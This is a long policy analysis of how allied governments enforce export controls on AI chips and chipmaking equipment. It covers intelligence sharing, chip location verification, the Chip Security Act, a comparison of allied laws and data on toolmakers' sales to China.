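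The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand formed the Export Enforcement Five in June 2023. These countries have shared secret intelligence for decades, so their agencies have less reason to withhold information to protect their sources. The group's best-known product is joint guidance to exporters on goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The group is much less useful for chips because its members see only part of the trade. ASML, Tokyo Electron, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all have their headquarters in other countries, and so do the intermediaries in the smuggling cases described earlier.

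Company employees are another source of information, particularly if their managers are among those breaking the law. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower incentive programme at BIS, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). An employee can describe a false label or a secret buyer without exposing an intelligence source. BIS would still need staff to separate good tips from mistaken or malicious ones.

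### A joint analysis centre

A joint centre would put analysts from several governments in one place, or on one secure network, to study suspicious buyers together. Unlike a network of investigators, these analysts could look for patterns before anyone has opened a case. For example, an analyst from Seoul might recognise the Kuala Lumpur company from the earlier refusal while an American colleague was looking at its new order.

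Governments have tried parts of this idea. President Obama ordered the creation of an Export Enforcement Coordination Center in 2010, mainly so that American agencies would stop investigating the same target without knowing it. In October 2024, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to report on violations of UN sanctions on North Korea, after Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that had done similar work. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so four of the main governments in the chip supply chain already report jointly on sanctions evasion.

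The team on North Korea has an easier job in one respect, because its members are enforcing sanctions that the UN Security Council adopted and so agree on what counts as a violation. Governments have no such agreement about chips, but a joint centre could still establish who owns the buyer and where the goods went. Each government would then decide how its own law applies.

Taiwan, whose companies make the chips and assemble many of the servers, would also be hard to include because most of the other governments do not recognise it diplomatically. They could work with its officials through a technical arrangement, as they do on other trade matters, although Beijing would probably object.

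Analysts who work in the same centre still face restrictions on what they may show each other. Intelligence agencies commonly require recipients to ask permission before passing on a report. If every useful document needs separate approval, the analysts may have little to compare except news articles. A centre would do best to begin with information its members can already share, such as licence refusals, shipping records and company registers, and add secret material when an inquiry needs it.

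### Unclassified summaries of secret intelligence

Agencies can share the conclusion of a secret report without revealing how they obtained the information, often by writing a short version that people with a lower clearance, or none, can read. If an intercepted phone call revealed who owns the Kuala Lumpur company, the agency might write that a listed Chinese group probably controls it and recommend asking for proof of ownership.

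Summaries have long been used to share sensitive information in fields other than chip controls. Since 1980, American courts have had procedures that allow prosecutors to replace some classified evidence with summaries. The UN publishes short accounts of why it has put people on its terrorism sanctions lists. These examples show that agencies can write such summaries, but both involve small numbers of important cases. BIS would need summaries on far more buyers, often within days.

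A summary can still reveal its source. If only three people knew who owned the company, they might infer from even a vague sentence that someone had been listening. The agency could wait until it found the same information elsewhere, but the company would keep buying in the meantime. The agency could also tell BIS to check a particular company register without explaining why.

Public records can sometimes replace secret intelligence. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters use specialised services to search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. They rate these checks as moderately effective and well suited to screening buyers before export. The searches would miss owners who use a friend or relative to hide their ownership, and secret intelligence is most valuable in those cases.

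The usefulness of a summary also depends on what the recipient wants to do with it. A licensing officer can delay a sale on reasonable suspicion, but a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The standard for listing a company falls somewhere between the two and varies by government, so "probably controls" might be enough for the US government but not for the Dutch. The recipient can't check whether the evidence meets its own standard, because the summary deliberately omits most of it. It would help to include how confident the analysts are and whether they had more than one source.

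### A shared end-user list

A shared list would let exporters or licensing officers in every participating country know when one government finds a suspicious buyer. This could greatly reduce the listing lag discussed earlier. Allied governments have already agreed on a common list of goods for Russia, but naming a company is more contentious because the company may be innocent and can lose a lot of money.

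Suppose five governments each maintain a list of 1,000 different companies, and 2% of the entries on each list are mistakes. Each government is then restricting 20 companies in error. If all five automatically adopt one another's lists, each restricts 5,000 companies, 100 of them in error. The error rate is still 2%, but each wrongly listed company now faces restrictions in five countries instead of one, so the total harm from errors is five times as large.

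Copying can also make weak evidence look strong. A Japanese official who finds a company on the American, British and Australian lists may assume that three governments investigated it, even if only the United States did and the other two copied its entry. Each entry should therefore identify the government that first proposed it and the kind of evidence that government had.

Courts can annul sanctions that a government copied from another body's list without giving the listed person a chance to respond. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he was on a UN sanctions list. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the measure as applied to him because the EU had not told him the reasons or given him a hearing. The following year, the UN created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from that list. A European government that copied names from a chip list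 could face the same objection, even if the original listing was lawful in the United States.

In the United States itself, a company's right to challenge its listing in court varies greatly by list. In 2021 a federal judge found weak evidence for the Pentagon's designation of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a military company and suspended the designation, which the Pentagon then dropped. Congress has exempted BIS's Entity List decisions from most of the ordinary rules on court review. If allies had copied both lists, they would have needed a way to learn about Xiaomi's removal and decide whether to follow it.

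A confidential warning list for licensing officers seems more workable than a binding public one. A match would lead to closer questions, but the national authority would still make its own decision and defend it in its own courts. Entries could expire after three years, similar to the period in the Wassenaar rules, unless the government that proposed them renewed them. However, exporters couldn't check the list themselves, so it wouldn't affect sales that need no licence. Allies could also publish a list of companies about which they all have evidence they are willing to defend.

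### Pooled customs data

If American records show 50 servers going to Malaysia and Malaysian records show 50 similarly heavy boxes of electrical components leaving for China, someone who sees both can spot that the servers may have been re-exported. Customs services already help each other when they suspect a particular trader. Pooling data would let them compare large numbers of records without first suspecting anyone.

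The closest existing system to one for sharing export-control information is the data exchange between the United States and Canada. Since 1990, each has used the other's import records to compile its own export statistics. This shows that two governments can routinely exchange detailed trade data for decades, but they do it to measure trade, not to catch smugglers. Importers in either country also have little reason to disguise their goods, unlike a company hiding AI servers.

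The main objection to sharing customs records is business secrecy, because they show who buys from whom, in what quantities and at what price, which competitors would want to know. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform on which BIS could give approved private auditors access to American export filings. For foreign governments, a system that answered only narrow questions would reveal less than a shared database. For example, Malaysian customs could ask whether a serial number appeared in American export records and receive only a yes or no.

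Descriptions of the goods are another weak point. Countries use the same customs codes only up to the first six digits, and an AI server can share those digits with an ordinary computer. Smugglers can also declare a false code. Serial numbers would identify goods much better, but customs forms generally don't require them.

A computer comparing honest and dishonest records would produce many false alarms. Suppose it examines 100,000 shipments a year, of which 100 are going to forbidden buyers. It flags 80% of the illegal shipments and, by mistake, 1% of the lawful ones. That gives 80 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 7% of the alerts are correct. Visiting all 1,079 buyers would require more than two thirds as many overseas checks as the 1,509 BIS made in 2023. Officials would need a second, cheaper test, such as a request for payment records, before sending anyone abroad or stopping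 a shipment.

### Checking where chips are

All the systems above depend on someone noticing a suspicious company or document. Checking a chip's location could reveal a diversion even if the paperwork looked perfect. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip controls assume governments can detect diversion through third countries but give them no means of doing so.

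Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to check a chip's location. Their ratings are expert judgements, not measured detection rates:

| Method | Expected effectiveness | Experience so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Some | People can forge the papers |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Well established | Expensive, and operators can stage a visit |
| Watching through fixed cameras | Medium | Used in weapons inspections | Operators could substitute fake video |
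| Directing staff on a live video tour | Medium | Some | Operators could substitute fake video |
| Demanding the return of random chips | High | New | Owners could swap serial numbers |
| Timing the chip's reply to a signal | High | New; a basic version works | It only works once the chip is running |

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators tried to deceive inspectors by filling a facility with dummy servers, which carried copied labels and serial numbers, in place of machines they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check everyone's credentials and confirm that the equipment runs.

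Under a system of random returns, owners would send chips in for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner of 2,000 chips had secretly sent 200 of them to China, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time. If only 20 were missing, the chance would fall to about 18%. An owner could still meet the deadline by having a courier fly a missing chip from southern China to Kuala Lumpur within a day, but would have to do this each time a missing chip was requested. The embassy would also need staff who could recognise a forgery.

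A trusted server at a known location can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret digital key. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most about 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore receives the answer 6 milliseconds after sending its message, the chip must be within about 600 kilometres. The nearest part of China is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there.

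A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip could be in China or in Malaysia on a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. To make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, the smuggler could extract its secret key and put it in another device near the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies this as the main security problem. The smuggler could also take over the trusted server.

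These attacks require more skill than falsifying a label, so the method could stop ordinary traders but not a well-funded intelligence service. Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, because making it impossible is unrealistic. That seems a sensible standard for catching smugglers, since a company that had to explain why a chip had stopped replying would attract attention even if BIS never found the chip.

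The method is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' internal software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper estimate for the servers is about the value of the shipment that Malaysia intercepted in October 2026. Researchers have built a basic prototype for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

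Location checks raise fewer concerns about business secrecy than pooled customs data, because a check can reveal a chip's general location without showing what it is computing. Foreign customers may still distrust the checks. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for chip tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips posed security risks. Customers in allied countries might also ask who receives the location data.

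Even a correct location does not show who is using a chip remotely, such as a Chinese company renting a server in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate this as moderately effective, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* quotes supporters who say it will make smuggling harder and protect American jobs.

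The bill doesn't require timing signals. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, signals to a trusted server, and other methods that the Commerce Secretary may choose. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that the March 2026 version keeps this choice, so one method is enough. The law's effect would therefore depend heavily on what Commerce chooses, since a certificate from the owner provides little assurance if the owner is smuggling the chips.

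Rehman, a blogger without legal training, finds that the March text sets longer deadlines than the original. Commerce would have a year, instead of 180 days, to require a checking method. It would also have a year to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. Requiring stronger methods might take about four years, with two for an assessment and up to two more for the requirement. Rehman also criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case support that criticism.

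A register of every exported chip's location and user would be optional. Omitting it could be a serious mistake, because BIS can't tell that a chip has failed to report unless it knows the chip exists. A complete register would also need data about re-exports from foreign governments and resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald expect that some of them would not supply it.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately said they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests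 for comment, so this is Foster's account alone, but the prototype and Nvidia's own development work make it believable. The association is right that the system is untested, because it has not faced determined smugglers on a large scale.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports with less risk. That could appeal to chip companies and to countries such as Malaysia, where American exporters now need licences to sell to most buyers. However, BIS could require the checks and still keep every existing restriction.

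The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates it at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. This doesn't include what companies would spend to comply.

The bill's prospects improved in December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, citing Politico). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on the text that day.

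If the requirements become law, American companies could install location checks without other governments' agreement. Investigating a missing chip would still require those governments' help. BIS has no police powers in Malaysia, for example, so it would have to ask Malaysian officials to search the building, question the owner or check customs records.

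## Comparing the law: what allied governments can control and do control

A warning about a suspicious buyer helps a Dutch or South Korean official only if that country's law lets the official stop the sale. In *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (CSIS, March 2025), Allen and Goldston compared American export control law with the laws of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They found that allies could mostly control advanced chips and chipmaking equipment even where no multilateral agreement covered them. But the allies' counterparts to the Entity List were weak or missing, and no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

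### What the study compared

The study covers controls on services as well as controls on items, buyers and uses. These restrict what a country's people and companies may do, even when the goods involved need no licence. Since October 2022, for example, an American engineer has needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if every machine in the factory is foreign.

For each kind of control, Allen and Goldston asked whether a government could act without a multilateral agreement and whether it could single out one country. For controls on items and buyers, they also asked whether it could control goods outside its territory. They based their answers on laws, official statements and conversations with allied officials, including some in Germany and Japan.

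Acting without a multilateral agreement matters because the Wassenaar Arrangement is slow. Members can usually add items only once a year, and an addition can take three years even when nobody objects. Every member must agree, so Russia can block any proposal, and Wassenaar's founding text rules out measures against a particular state. Some members have therefore started to adopt the same controls nationally without waiting for Russia, an approach diplomats call "Wassenaar minus one".

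American and allied laws on uses and services differ less in their wording than in how governments have applied them. Both mainly concern weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. In October 2022, BIS decided that helping China make advanced chips could support such weapons, and it used this reasoning to control the work of American engineers. Allied governments had similar wording in their laws but didn't interpret it that way.

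China has gone further than U.S. allies. Its 2024 dual-use regulation created a list of restricted foreign companies and lets Beijing control goods made abroad with Chinese technology. A government that wants such powers can evidently enact them within a few years.

### Authority, capacity and willingness

Allen and Goldston separate three things a country needs for effective controls. Authority is the legal power to impose them. Capacity is the money, staff and technology to process licences and catch violations. Willingness is the desire to use both for a particular aim, such as keeping advanced chips out of China. The distinction is useful because each shortage has a different remedy. A parliament can pass a law to provide authority or a budget to provide capacity, but neither will help if the government doesn't want to act.

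A lack of legal authority explains fewer of the gaps in allied controls than one might expect. When Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023, they used existing laws, and Japan's dates from 1949. Allied officials have also said that after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing laws to impose restrictions they had thought would require new legislation. A government that says its law doesn't allow a control may therefore not have examined that law thoroughly.

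Still, a power that depends on a broad reading of an old law is less secure than an explicit one. If the Dutch government adopted the American reasoning and barred a Dutch engineer from repairing machines in a Chinese chip factory, the engineer could argue in court that the repairs had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, and might win.

Allied governments can be unwilling to impose controls because their companies would lose sales and Beijing might retaliate. The day after BIS issued its December 2024 rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chipmaking and weapons. Former American officials also say that some allied governments don't see the security case for controls aimed at China. Compensation won't persuade a government that thinks the policy is wrong, though it might win over one that fears economic losses.

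Capacity is harder to compare. According to Allen and Goldston, the United States allocated $222.4 million to BIS for fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office, BAFA, in 2025. The Senate staff gave a lower figure for BIS, and BAFA also runs energy and business programmes. Workloads also differ. Dutch officials can watch one dominant maker of lithography machines fairly closely, whereas Taiwan has many server makers and traders.

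### The American extension of December 2024

In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, addressing some of the differences between national laws by applying US law abroad. A foreign machine can fall under the rule if it contains a single American chip, and a chip counts as American if American equipment was used to make it. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition covers practically every chip in the world, and a modern chipmaking machine can hardly work without chips.

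BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Suppose a South Korean company and a Japanese one make similar machines of a type covered by the rule, and both want to sell to a factory in China. The South Korean company needs a licence from BIS, even if it builds the machine at home and ships it from there. The Japanese company doesn't need one under this rule, but it needs a Japanese licence if the machine is on Japan's control list.

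BIS applied the rule to South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory because it decided the country lacked "equivalent controls". Allen and Goldston thought Seoul might later earn an exemption by adopting controls like the American ones.

An ally's controls can count as "equivalent" without being identical to American ones. Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions although neither had put China's main chipmakers on a list of restricted buyers or controlled its own engineers' work in Chinese factories. The exemption gives allies a reason to control the same machines as the United States, but leaves their companies free to make some sales that American competitors can't. Once a country is exempt, it has little reason to close the remaining gaps unless it fears losing the exemption.

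### The Netherlands

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its EUV machines to China, according to the business news site Verdict. The government's controls on DUV machines came later and in stages. The first regulation, published on 30 June 2023 and in force from 1 September, requires exporters of certain advanced equipment to apply for a licence from the Central Import and Export Office, according to the law firm Bird & Bird (2023).

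The regulation defines the equipment by its technology or by a performance threshold, according to the English translation in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*. Among ASML's DUV machines, it covered the NXT:2000 series and better. These immersion machines print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the silicon.

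The next stage began on 7 September 2024, when the Netherlands extended its export controls to the 1970i and 1980i, two immersion machines from about the middle of ASML's range. Trade minister Reinette Klever justified the change on security grounds in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

Washington had already claimed control over some sales of these two models through its zero threshold for American content, so the Dutch rule largely changed which government made the decision. This change helped ASML, which had struggled with separate Dutch and American requirements, and addressed Dutch parliament members' concerns about sovereignty. It also means the September 2024 rule reduced Chinese purchases only if Dutch officials were stricter than American ones or covered more factories.

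A few days later, the Dutch government announced that ASML would also need a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for newly controlled machines it had already sold to China (Digital Watch's *Netherlands aligns with US on ASML export restrictions*). On 1 April 2025, it extended licensing to some measuring and inspection equipment. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) described this as an expansion to "a very limited number of technologies and goods".

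None of these rules names China. In April 2023, the Dutch trade minister called the policy "country-neutral" and said officials judged each application on the product, its use, the end user and the destination. Because they consider the destination, officials can refuse a sale to China and approve the same machine for Taiwan.

The Dutch have used the same EU provision several times, so they clearly have the authority to control more machines, but in late 2026 they are unwilling to. On 26 November, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions in the MATCH Act went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would "not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

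### Japan

In March 2023, Japan announced that it would require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that no multilateral agreement covered, and the rule took effect that July. Japan relied on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which allows the government to control exports that could harm international peace and security. The trade minister said that Japan had no particular country in mind, but it simplified the procedure for about forty friendly countries and regions, which do not include China.

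Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan, unlike the United States, would not apply a presumption of denial, so a Chinese buyer has a better chance of getting a machine from Japan than the list of 23 controlled types suggests.

Japan has kept expanding its export controls. In September 2024, it added certain scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips. In January 2025, the trade ministry announced plans to add 21 more items, including chipmaking equipment, and China immediately protested.

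Japan's controls on buyers have grown too, but for a different purpose. Its end-user list names organisations that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The ministry added 42 organisations in January 2025, and Japanese officials told Allen and Goldston that they also planned a list of buyers likely to divert goods to military uses. In October 2025, Japan widened its controls on unlisted goods that could end up in conventional weapons. These changes could cover a Chinese chipmaker that supplies the army, but would be much harder to apply to a commercial factory making advanced chips for phones or data centres.

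Japan's lack of a foreign direct product rule has already let companies avoid one of its export controls. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan required individual licences for exports to that country of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals used in chipmaking. A World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston found that Japanese companies moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal, and it greatly weakened the control. Companies would find it harder to move production of complex machines, but they could do the same with simpler parts.

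### Germany and the European Union

The EU has a common list of dual-use goods, but its member states issue the licences, investigate companies and prosecute violations. A government could in theory require a licence for everything on the list and approve every application. Article 9 of the EU's 2021 regulation also lets member states add items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it for chipmaking equipment, and Spain, France, Germany and Italy have also adopted national controls.

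National lists create gaps inside the EU's single market, because a machine that needs a licence in one member state may not need one in another. The European Commission had said it lacked the legal power to adopt uniform controls of its own. But in September 2025, it used the existing regulation to add advanced computing chips, quantum computers and several kinds of chipmaking and testing equipment to the common list. Russia had blocked such controls at Wassenaar. Since 15 November 2025, all 27 member states have had to require licences for these goods.

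The EU still has no counterpart to the Entity List. To restrict a named Chinese company, it would have to use sanctions, which every member state must agree to. The EU used sanctions widely against Russia after 2022, but a single government that depends heavily on trade with China could block similar measures against SMIC.

Germany matters because Carl Zeiss makes the optical components in ASML's EUV machines. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that American officials had asked Germany to stop shipping such components to China and that Berlin was reluctant. That July, Germany added some chipmaking equipment to its national control list, including tools for dry etching and wafer inspection. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany did this to align with the American controls.

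The same officials said that German export controls apply in principle to all countries and that singling one out would require sanctions. They also said that Germany effectively exempts EU members and other allies from its national controls. A rule that formally applies to all countries can therefore affect mainly a few.

### South Korea

Until August 2024, South Korean law tied the government's control list to the multilateral groups. An amendment to the Foreign Trade Act then also allowed controls that follow "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". Seoul can now probably copy a control agreed by a smaller group of countries, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands did for chipmaking equipment. The wording gives less support for a control that South Korea introduces alone.

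Allen and Goldston found that Seoul had not used this new power on advanced chip technology by March 2025. Its list of restricted buyers followed UN sanctions, so it didn't include companies such as SMIC and Huawei. Its controls on uses and services concerned weapons of mass destruction.

The reluctance is understandable, because Beijing could hurt South Korean chipmakers both by buying less from them and by interfering with their factories in China. SK Hynix and Samsung invested more than $20 billion in factories in the Chinese cities of Dalian and Xi'an in 2020 and 2021. In 2022, about 60% of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China, although that figure includes chips for companies like Apple that assemble their products there.

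South Korea is much stricter about protecting its own technology. A separate law requires companies to get the trade ministry's approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies", and the government has used it to stop transfers to China that would harm South Korean firms. A comparison limited to export control law would miss this restriction. But the law protects the competitive position of South Korean industry, so it won't always cover what the US government wants to deny China. For example, a sale of ordinary equipment to a Chinese factory might not threaten any South Korean trade secret.

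### Taiwan

Taiwan belongs to none of the multilateral groups but bases its main dual-use list on the EU's. In early 2025, it was the only ally in the study with China-specific controls, which covered 12 categories of equipment for turning silicon wafers into chips. Separate laws restrict Taiwanese investment in Chinese chip production and restrict travel to China by people who work on sensitive technology.

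In June 2025, Taiwan added 601 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, including Huawei and SMIC. Taiwanese companies have since needed government permission to sell controlled goods to either company. The change made outdated a CSIS finding from three months earlier that no ally had publicly restricted China's AI and chip companies in this way. Taiwan published another update to the list on 9 June 2026, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026).

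Taiwan does not copy the American list automatically. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that a local researcher urged the government to review companies the United States listed before 2022 and decide case by case whether to list them too.

A list of buyers did not stop AI servers from going to companies that weren't on it. Exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was still not a crime in Taiwan in June 2026, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. This is probably why an August 2026 case concerned false paperwork. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and Supermicro, with using it to send 74 servers to China through Japan and Indonesia, and customs officers seized another 56 before they left (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is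 working with the US to stop AI servers*).

In October 2026, economy minister Kung Ming-hsin confirmed a plan to add AI servers and advanced chips to Taiwan's control list. Offenders would face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*). The fine is about a third of the price of one server in the Earthmade case, so any deterrence would have to come mainly from the prison sentence.

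Taiwan's new controls might apply to every customer in China, not just to listed companies, according to people familiar with the plan who spoke to Bloomberg (summarised in 自由時報 [Liberty Times], *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責*, 2026). The ministry intends to align local rules with the American foreign direct product rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). If Taiwan required its own licence for the exports that the American rule covers, its prosecutors could charge a smuggler under Taiwanese law without relying on Washington's claim of jurisdiction.

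Kung linked these plans to commitments in Taiwan's 2026 trade agreement with the United States, which cut American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. The tariff cut looks like a side payment, which can persuade a government to join a coalition. But the minister gave no starting date in October, and on 6 December the ministry was still studying the wider controls and discussing them with companies. Stan reports that the ministry was also working with American investigators and had held 18 sessions that year to remind businesses of the rules.

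The plans deal with goods, but Taiwan also has a gap in services. The CSIS study found no controls on services in Taiwan's export law. In August 2024, a research institute funded by the Taiwanese government found that the Chinese company Bitmain had employed Taiwanese engineers remotely to help design controlled AI chips, which TSMC then made. The engineers didn't have to travel to China, so the travel rules didn't apply.

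### The gaps that remain

Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce Department official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the expected Dutch and Japanese controls would leave out named buyers, the work of Dutch and Japanese citizens in advanced Chinese factories, and supplies for Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment. Nearly four years later, much of that list still stands. The table combines the latest known position in each country, which for Germany, Japan and South Korea is mostly that of 2025:

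| Gap | American rules | Allied rules |
|---|---|---|
| Named buyers | The Entity List includes Huawei, SMIC and many other Chinese chip companies | Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC. Japan's list concerns weapons and military uses, and South Korea's follows UN sanctions. The Netherlands and Germany can restrict named buyers only through sanctions |
| Servicing of installed machines | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China | The Netherlands requires a licence for spare parts and software updates for controlled machines. No ally in the CSIS study controlled engineers' work in advanced Chinese chip factories |
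| Components | Exporters need a licence for many items that help China build its own chipmaking equipment | The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 had no equivalent, and Germany hesitated in 2024 to block optical parts |
| Older DUV machines | American rules cover some immersion machines for advanced factories. The MATCH Act would go further | The Netherlands requires a licence for the 1970i, the 1980i and better models, but not for simpler DUV machines |

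Differences in which buyers governments name matter most for equipment that isn't advanced enough to be on a control list. An American company needs a licence to sell such a machine to a listed SMIC factory, while a Dutch company may be able to ship a similar one without a licence. Taiwan's listing of SMIC doesn't change this, because the main toolmakers are based elsewhere.

Control over servicing could be the most powerful existing Dutch tool, because it reaches machines already in Chinese factories. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China. Some support seems to have continued, since the MATCH Act would target help for equipment already delivered there (EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026)). The licences that determine which machines ASML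 still supports, and on what terms, are not public.

The gap in components will probably become more important as Chinese toolmakers improve. A German mirror or Japanese valve that is harmless by itself can save a Chinese company years of work on its own lithography or etching machine. Such parts are also hard to control because they are smaller than finished machines, more companies make them, and many have uses outside the chip industry.

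### Licence decisions behind the texts

Two countries with the same control list can sell very different amounts to China, because a licence requirement lets officials refuse a sale but doesn't require them to. Suppose one country controls 23 types of machine and another controls 10, and Chinese factories want to buy $100 million worth of each type from each country. If the first country approves 95% of the value, it blocks $115 million, while the second blocks $1 billion if it refuses everything on its list.

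Dutch law does not ban the export of EUV machines to China, yet ASML has never been able to ship one there. Looking only at countrywide controls would therefore make the Netherlands seem lenient. US controls, by contrast, have been looser in practice than they appear, since BIS approved large exports to Huawei and SMIC while both were on the Entity List.

Governments publish few decisions on individual licences for chips or chipmaking equipment, partly to protect applicants' business secrets. They may also restrict buyers without saying so. Allen and Goldston write only that allies had not "publicly" adopted controls aimed at China or its chip companies. A ministry can keep a private list of customers whose applications it will refuse, or call a manufacturer and advise it not to apply. Even a complete record of refusals would leave out orders that companies turned down because they expected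 the government to refuse a licence.

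## Sales data: what China bought after the controls

Governments keep most licence decisions secret, but the companies that make chipmaking machines have records of what they sold. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), draws on those records. The bipartisan committee, which investigates competition with the CCP, asked Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for sales data from 2022 to early 2025, and all five cooperated.

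In 2024 the five companies took in $38 billion from China, 66% more than in 2022, when the broad controls began. China accounted for 39% of their combined revenue. The five have an estimated 80% to 85% of the world market, so China's total purchases of foreign machines were probably somewhat larger.

The committee's figures describe trade that the rules allowed or that governments licensed. It did not look for illegal sales, and it doesn't claim that any of the companies broke American, Dutch or Japanese law. The smuggling estimates discussed earlier concern finished AI chips and are far less certain than these figures.

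The companies' financial years differ, so their "2024" figures cover slightly different periods. The committee accepted the companies' numbers as accurate and cites most of them only as documents in its files, which outsiders can't check. It also used the study to argue for tighter controls. But the companies had no obvious reason to exaggerate their sales to China to a hostile committee.

### Sales to restricted companies

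The Select Committee calls a Chinese company "restricted" if it, or a known parent or affiliate, is on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or the Treasury's securities list. The Pentagon and Treasury lists aren't export controls, so an American toolmaker didn't always need a licence to sell to a restricted company.

Every toolmaker had the same five restricted companies among its top 30 Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024. They were SMIC's Beijing company, the flash-memory maker YMTC, and three newer chipmakers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which the committee links to Huawei. BIS listed these three only in December 2024, so for most of this period anyone could sell them equipment not under a countrywide control.

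The date of listing makes a great difference to the comparison between American and foreign sellers:

| | US toolmakers | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 sales to companies already restricted at the time | $0.79 billion | $4.21 billion |
| Change in those sales since 2022 | Down 56% | More than tripled |
| Those sales as a share of worldwide revenue, 2024 | 2% (Lam and KLA only) | 9% |
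| Share of worldwide revenue from companies restricted by February 2025 | 20% (Lam and KLA only) | 19% |

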